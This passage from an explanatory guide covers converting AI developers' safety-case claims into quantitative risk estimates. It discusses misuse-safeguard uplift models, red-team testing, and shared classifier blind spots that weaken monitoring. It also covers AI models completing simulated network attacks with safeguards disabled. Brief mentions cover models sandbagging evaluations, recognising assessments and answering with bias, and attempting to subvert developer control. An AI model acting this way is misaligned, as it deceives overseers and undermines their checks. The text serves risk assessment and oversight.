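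0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.13)) + 0.1 × (1 − e^(−2.45)) ≈ 0.20

So there is about a 20% chance of at least one extra fraud. Slightly less than half of that chance comes from the case where the classifier works badly.

Putting the average rate of 0.362 into the formula would give 30%, which is too high. It would also give only a 0.6% chance of three or more extra frauds in a year, when the correct figure is about 4.5%. Both figures are wrong because extra frauds are concentrated in the case where the classifier works badly, so most years have none and a bad year can have several.

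The correction is large enough to matter even in a model with broad likelihood bands. With the claims as stated, the chance of at least one extra fraud is 7.7%, or odds of about 1 to 12. This is just below the highest band that Wisakanto and colleagues use, which starts at odds of 1 to 10, while a 20% chance is inside that band.

### Which numbers came from the safety case

The table links each input to its claim or other source.

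| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Attempts a year in which a criminal asks for help | Fraud reports and customer records |
| 10% and 30% | Chance of success without and with help | Past cases and a controlled trial |
| 95% | Requests the filters stop if the classifier works as expected | First safety claim |
| 80% | Remaining requests that monitoring stops in time, on the same condition | Second safety claim |
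| One classifier | Why both safeguards can get worse together | System description in the safety case |
| 10% | Chance that the classifier assumption is false | Assessor's judgement |
| 50% and 40% | What the safeguards stop if it is false | Tests on unfamiliar kinds of fraud |
| 0.05 | Extra frauds a year through the unfiltered version | Assessor's estimate |

Only two of the numbers are safety claims. The detail about the classifier affects the answer more than either claim does, even though it has no number attached. An assessor who used only the percentages would have stopped at 0.08.

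### Varying the 10%

The 10% has the weakest support of any input, and there is no better figure to look up. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that AI models change so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards realistically or collect systematic data on how well they work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate even though developers have made their safeguards more robust. This is a reason to doubt very low values. The assessor should therefore try several values for this input.

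| Chance that the assumption is false | Extra frauds a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.15 | 13% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.59 | 28% |
| 50% | 1.29 | 52% |

Each percentage point adds about 0.023 extra frauds a year, so a 5.6% chance doubles the estimate from 0.13. Even if the assessor were certain of the classifier, the company couldn't meet a 10% limit on the chance of any extra fraud, because the top row is already above 10%. It would need better safeguards or fewer unfiltered accounts to meet that limit.

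The calculation also shows where more work would help. If the company improved the filters so that they missed half as many requests when the classifier works as expected, the estimate would fall by 0.036. Evidence that lowered the chance of a bad classifier from 10% to 5% would reduce it by 0.116, about three times as much. The company could also give monitoring a separate classifier. If the assumption about that classifier also had a 10% chance of being false, but for unrelated reasons, it would be correct to average the two safeguards separately, and the estimate would fall from 0.312 to 0.18.

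### A published model of misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) includes a risk estimate in the safety case itself. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't use an inability argument. The top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't increase expected harm above some threshold, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of money per year.

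In the fraud example, a safeguard stops a fixed share of requests. Clymer and colleagues instead measure how long it takes a person to get help. Experts write a set of harmful requests to represent the pathway, and a skilled red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many useful answers each member has after a given amount of time. A separate test estimates how long it takes to recover from an account ban, and the developer adds that time to the red team's totals. This approach accounts for repeated requests, because a person who keeps trying spends more time.

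The model then combines three kinds of input:

| Source | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Experts on the threat | Attempts a year, damage per success, how long people will persist, and their chance of success without the assistant after a given time |
| Tests of the assistant's abilities | Chance of success after a given time with an unprotected assistant, and how many requests a person makes in that time |
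| Tests of the safeguards | Extra time needed to get a given number of requests answered |

The output is the expected extra damage per year. For each situation, the model applies the usual risk equation, with the chance of success averaged over the different lengths of time that people are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success rates for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would never give a positive uplift, because safeguards can only slow people down.)

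The paper gives no values for these inputs and refers readers to an interactive website, so the numbers here are invented to show how the model works. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year. Half of the people give up after 30 days and half after 60, and the safeguards double the time everything takes. Someone who spends 60 days with the protected assistant then gets as far as they would have in 30 days with an unprotected one.

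| Time spent | Success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| 60 days | 8% | 28% | 12% |
| Average | 5% | 20% | 7.5% |

The unprotected assistant adds 20 × 0.15, or 3, successes a year, and the protected one adds 20 × 0.025, or 0.5. The safeguards work here because people give up. If everyone were willing to spend twice as long, the same safeguards would reduce the risk much less, so the experts' estimate of persistence matters as much as the red team's results.

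### Sudden failure and other limits

Clymer and colleagues plan for safeguard failures by limiting how long they can last. The red team keeps testing after release, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check that a month is short enough, they simulate all the safeguards suddenly becoming useless. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because each attempt takes a long time.

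A similar promise would help the fraud company. Suppose the classifier works at the start of the year, has a 10% chance of failing later, and would be fixed a month after failing. The expected number of extra frauds through the filtered service would be about 0.10 instead of 0.312. This reduction depends on somebody noticing the failure. If the classifier was faulty from the start and nobody had noticed, the expected number would still be 0.312.

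The three safeguards in the published safety case also share a weakness. The developer bans accounts and fixes faults partly based on what the classifiers flag, so a blind spot in the classifiers could weaken all three. The main test captures some of this, because when the classifiers miss a red-team request, the red team gets its answer and also avoids the time penalty for a ban, and the result reflects both effects. The test would not capture a blind spot that the red team never finds, but the developer has other ways to learn about it, such as public reports and rewards for people who report faults.

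Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Two of the assumptions are that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Together, they exclude the possibility that the assistant tempts more people to try. Including that possibility raised the fraud estimate from 0.08 to as much as 1.1. The developer could allow for it by entering a higher number of attempts for the protected assistant than for no assistant, but the published formula uses the same number for both.

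The method is also less suitable when there are many routes to harm, because no set of requests is likely to represent them all. The same is true when someone can do serious damage with a few requests in a few days, because a response that takes a month would come too late. Clymer and colleagues call their work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and warn that making every input conservative could produce false alarms that burden developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one way, but not the only way, to connect tests of safeguards to decisions.

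Many of the claims rest on expert judgement, including the claim that the experts' inputs are conservative, and these judgements can greatly affect the result. For example, GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses expert judgement and historical cases to convert a hypothetical test result into an annual risk. It estimates that AI systems which raised the share of science graduates able to make a dangerous virus by 10 percentage points, and also helped with planning, might increase the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. It equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Halving the deaths per epidemic would halve the extra expected deaths, even if the AI systems' capabilities stayed the same.

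The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper argues that each part of the estimate is conservative but doesn't give a probability that this is false. The resulting risk is therefore comparable to the 0.08 in the fraud example, not the 0.312. An assessor could adjust it the same way, by rerunning the model with much weaker safeguards and weighting the two results. The simulation of sudden failure already provides most of what the second run needs, but the assessor would still have to choose the weight.

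## Checking, recording and updating the estimate

An assessor who returns to the invoice-fraud estimate a year later will need to know which version of the safety case the 95% came from and what the company meant by that figure. A short record for each transferred item keeps this information together. The example in the table is an invented claim about an AI agent that a developer sells to businesses.

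| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source claim and version | "The agent cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help." Claim 3.4, safety case version 2.1, 14 May 2026 |
| Original meaning | One version of the agent failed all 20 attempts on a simulated network with no security staff, at up to $200 per attempt |
| Evidence, and who has seen it | Test report and full logs, which the assessor has read |
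| Event in the risk model | The agent, working alone, takes control of a firm's network |
| Number and unit | At most 14% per attempt, with 95% confidence |
| Adjustments and reasons | Doubled to 28%, because criminals may spend more than $200. No reduction for security staff, because nobody measured their effect |
| Dependencies | Claim 3.6 relies on the same simulated network. Both claims fail if the agent held back during testing |
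| Expiry conditions | A new model, new tools or a bigger budget; a similar agent succeeding on the same network; otherwise 14 November 2026 |

The original meaning needs its own field because a short claim can leave out important details. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone who had read only the public statement could reasonably have used 1.3 in a risk model.

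The version matters because developers revise their documents. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review and said it expected the public report to change too. Two people who cite that report may therefore have read different texts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages not in the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, and an assessor can do the same in the third field.

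Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to document the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each risk estimate. They criticize current methods for often leaving critical assumptions unstated, so that nobody can verify how far a safety claim extends. The template has the same purpose but covers one borrowed claim rather than one estimated risk. An assessor could use both, citing several transfer records in the rationale for a pathway's likelihood band. The fields for original meaning and expiry need the most care, because the safety case's author wrote the claim for a different purpose and may withdraw it without telling the assessor.

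### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can trace a number in the result back to a measurement or judgment. In the example, the 28% comes from a 14% bound that an expert decided to double, and the 14% comes from 20 failed attempts. If the reviewer found in the logs that three of those attempts crashed before the agent did anything, only 17 would count, and the bound would rise to 16% and the adjusted figure to 32%.

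Barrett and colleagues call this connection to evidence "tethering" and combine it with three other checks. The argument has to be coherent, its simplifications have to be "true enough" for the decision, and it has to agree with outside sources or any disagreement has to be explained. For example, treating a simulated network as a real one might be true enough for deciding whether to run more tests, but not for setting an insurance premium.

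Barrett and colleagues also worry that people now use AI to write safety documents that look coherent but that nobody understands. They propose, among other remedies, testing whether the decision-maker can explain, predict, challenge and revise the reasoning. For instance, a reviewer could ask the assessor to predict what happens to the annual risk if the number of attackers doubles, then run the model to check. They have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

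Next, the reviewer should vary the assumptions that affect the estimate most. For example, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of the software skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on one choice it made in the analysis. An assessor who uses a measurement like that should run the risk model with each reasonable choice. If a large change in an input barely changes the result, an error in that input matters less.

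Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of inputs changing together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45, and that AI capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that gets better at writing malware will probably also get better at hiding it. The reviewer should therefore change related inputs together, even if there isn't time to try every pair.

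It also helps to check which conclusions stay the same when the model changes. Two versions of a risk model may give annual losses that differ by a factor of five, yet both show that faster monitoring would prevent more harm than stricter filters. The developer can act on that ranking before anyone settles the total, but a regulator applying a numerical limit needs the total itself.

To check for omitted pathways, the reviewer can collect recent incidents from outside the safety case and try to place each one in the risk model. An incident that fits nowhere suggests a missing pathway. Incident reports seldom record what the AI contributed, so they are poor sources of probabilities, but they can still show that a kind of event occurs. Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems* thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.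 If the reviewer can't show that the omitted pathways add little risk, the total needs the label "at least".

### When a safety case supports itself

When a risk model uses a safety case that cites the model's own results, a claim can appear to gain support even though nobody has learned anything new.

Suppose a developer's safety case claims that monitoring stops 90% of attacks. An assessor is 80% confident in this and thinks monitoring would stop only 50% if the claim were false. With 100 attacks a year, the expected number that get past monitoring is:

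0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18

The developer has promised to keep this number below 20, so the next version of the safety case cites the estimate: "An independent risk assessment found that attacks remain within our limit, which confirms that monitoring is effective." The assessor reads this while updating the model and treats it as new evidence, judging it twice as likely to appear if the monitoring claim is true as if it is false. This doubles the odds that the claim is true, from 4:1 to 8:1. The developer then cites the new estimate, and the process repeats.

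| Round | Confidence in the monitoring claim | Expected attacks that get past monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 80% | 18 |
| After the safety case cites it | 89% | 14.4 |
| After the next version cites that | 94% | 12.4 |

The estimate has fallen by almost a third without any new tests. Every citation is accurate, so a reviewer who only checks the quoted figures against their sources would find nothing wrong.

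To catch double counting, the reviewer can list the original observations behind each document and count each one once. Here, the safety case and the risk assessment both rely on the same monitoring tests, so the assessment adds no evidence that monitoring works. The developer may still cite the figure of 18 to show what the claim implies for annual harm, as long as the assessor doesn't use that citation to raise confidence in the claim.

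Language models can create a less obvious loop when an assessor uses them as simulated experts to estimate how dangerous a new AI model is, because they may share its design and much of its training data. *Open Problems* adds that more capable systems may recognise that they are taking part in an assessment and give biased answers. Using another company's model removes only part of this problem, since companies train on similar data. Where measured results exist, checking the simulated experts against them is a better remedy.

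### What earlier safety estimates got wrong

The Nimrod safety case, which Haddon-Cave reviewed in 2009, had plenty of structure but was not checked enough. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The safety case had rated fuel leaks in that part of the aircraft "improbable", although leaks were common in the fleet's records. It had also left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about another 30% "unclassified". A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, contributed to these failures.

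A careful transfer would probably have caught the error. An assessor building a fire pathway needs the number of fuel leaks per year, so they would have had to replace "improbable" with a count from the maintenance records. They would also have used the open hazards to look for further scenarios. But this depends on somebody doing the work, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, had supported the safety case without reading the reports behind it.

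In his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about 12%, so it couldn't support either estimate. The engineers had other evidence. Feynman cited nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought that mature designs and special care might bring the rate down to around 1 in 100. For the solid rocket boosters, by contrast, NASA argued in one document that because people would be on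 board, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". That is a goal, so an assessor would have had nothing to enter in the evidence field.

The Challenger accident was strong evidence against the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 0.025% at that rate and 22% at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, which is almost 900 times higher. A better transfer would have rejected the managers' figure but might not have produced the right one. NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights and later estimated the risk of the early flights at roughly 1 in 10, so even the engineers were probably too optimistic.

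The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US nuclear regulator in 1975, was much more rigorous. *Open Problems* describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. Its executive summary compared the danger from 100 nuclear plants with the danger from meteorites, which made the risk sound tiny and well understood. After critics objected, the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978, the group praised the method but said the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

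Shared failures were one source of doubt, and for some of them the study used the geometric midpoint between complete independence and complete dependence. For the insulin pump's alarm and cut-off, this would give 1.1%, from a range of 0.25% to 5%. The midpoint is convenient but isn't based on evidence about the particular safeguards. A record with fields for adjustments and dependencies would have shown this choice and kept the wide range next to the headline number, though it couldn't have shown whether that number was correct.

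The study's account of how accidents happen proved more reliable than its summary. It had identified human error and small coolant leaks as important causes, and both contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

### When an estimate expires

Inability claims can expire quickly. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI model had, for the first time, completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help.

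METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June. An assessor who concluded that month that OpenAI's models couldn't compromise such a network, and scheduled the next review for the following June, would have relied on a false assumption for at least half the year. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had also expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

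Tests of separate skills gave limited warning. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network-attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. On avoiding detection, they scored 51% and 52%, respectively. Small improvements can add up over a long attack. If an attack has 20 independent steps and each must work the first time, a model that succeeds at 85% of steps completes the attack 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 82% of the time.

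GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the old test remains a valid finding, and a record that names this model can keep it. But the December result makes any wider claim about "current models" out of date, along with any estimate that used the failure as a bottleneck. A company's defenders have to consider every model that attackers can use, so a result from one developer's model can make a record about another's out of date.

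The assessor also shouldn't replace a 0% chance of success with 100%, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The five hours in Shanklin's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest of 12 runs, so it shouldn't go into a risk model as the typical time. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets" came from different tests, so both results can be right. In the risk model, the step "the AI can do this at all" no longer limits the pathway, and the estimate now depends on safeguards, defenders and attackers' access to the AI.

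When the evidence changes, the assessor doesn't always have to remove the whole item. The steps of a network attack may stay the same for years while their probabilities change every few months, so the assessor can give the steps and the probabilities separate expiry conditions.

### What the experts left open

*Open Problems* reports general agreement among its 22 experts that new evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed calendar alone would not be enough. Possible triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation, or the failure of a core assumption. The experts reached no consensus on how often to update. A sensible compromise is to combine triggers with a deadline, as in the example record, because a trigger works only if somebody notices it.

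Participants also favoured a system that tracks each assumption together with its evidence and confidence level. Incident databases, threat intelligence and logs of how people use AI models could show which assumptions had failed. It is less clear who would run it. Developers hold the usage logs, governments hold much of the intelligence, and an outside modeller may have neither. Participants also worried that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up.

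Validation was harder still. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that assessors most want to estimate have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the model. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of the damage vary by source, and as criminals adopt AI it becomes harder to find a baseline for attacks made without it. The workshop did not resolve what standard of validation would be good enough.

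The participants did suggest validating parts of a model. Suppose a risk model assumes that an AI assistant raises novices' chance of completing a hacking task from 10% to 30%. The assessor writes down this prediction before seeing the results of a controlled trial. If the chance rises to only 15% in the trial, the assessor learns that this input was too high and has some reason to doubt other inputs from the same experts. The trial doesn't measure how many novices will try or how much damage they would do. Other proposed measures test the model's consistency, not its accuracy. One example is checking whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays stable when different experts supply the numbers.

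### Who can check the developer's evidence

Most assessors can't read a developer's test logs, so they depend on the few outsiders who can. Until recently, even those outsiders worked under tight restrictions. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to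 Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, whose tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and tests of its monitoring |
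| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's work comes closest to checking a safety case. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI examining claims such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", which could easily be a leaf claim in a safety case. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

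Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review, lasting six weeks. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise calls the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which matters because the workshop's participants warned against letting the same organisation both provide services to a developer and audit it.

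An assessor can note in each record's evidence field whether an outsider saw the raw data, what the outsider wasn't allowed to see, and who paid for the work. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess, and each of those questions is a reason to keep a wide range. Safety cases are still immature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", so outsiders may often be checking separate claims before a complete argument exists.

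OpenAI's first assessments also concentrate on training and on how it uses models internally. An assessor may learn a good deal from them about scheming, but little about how many dangerous requests from customers a filter stops. For a pathway that begins with such a request, the developer's own test report may still be the only evidence. If it is, the record should include that fact.
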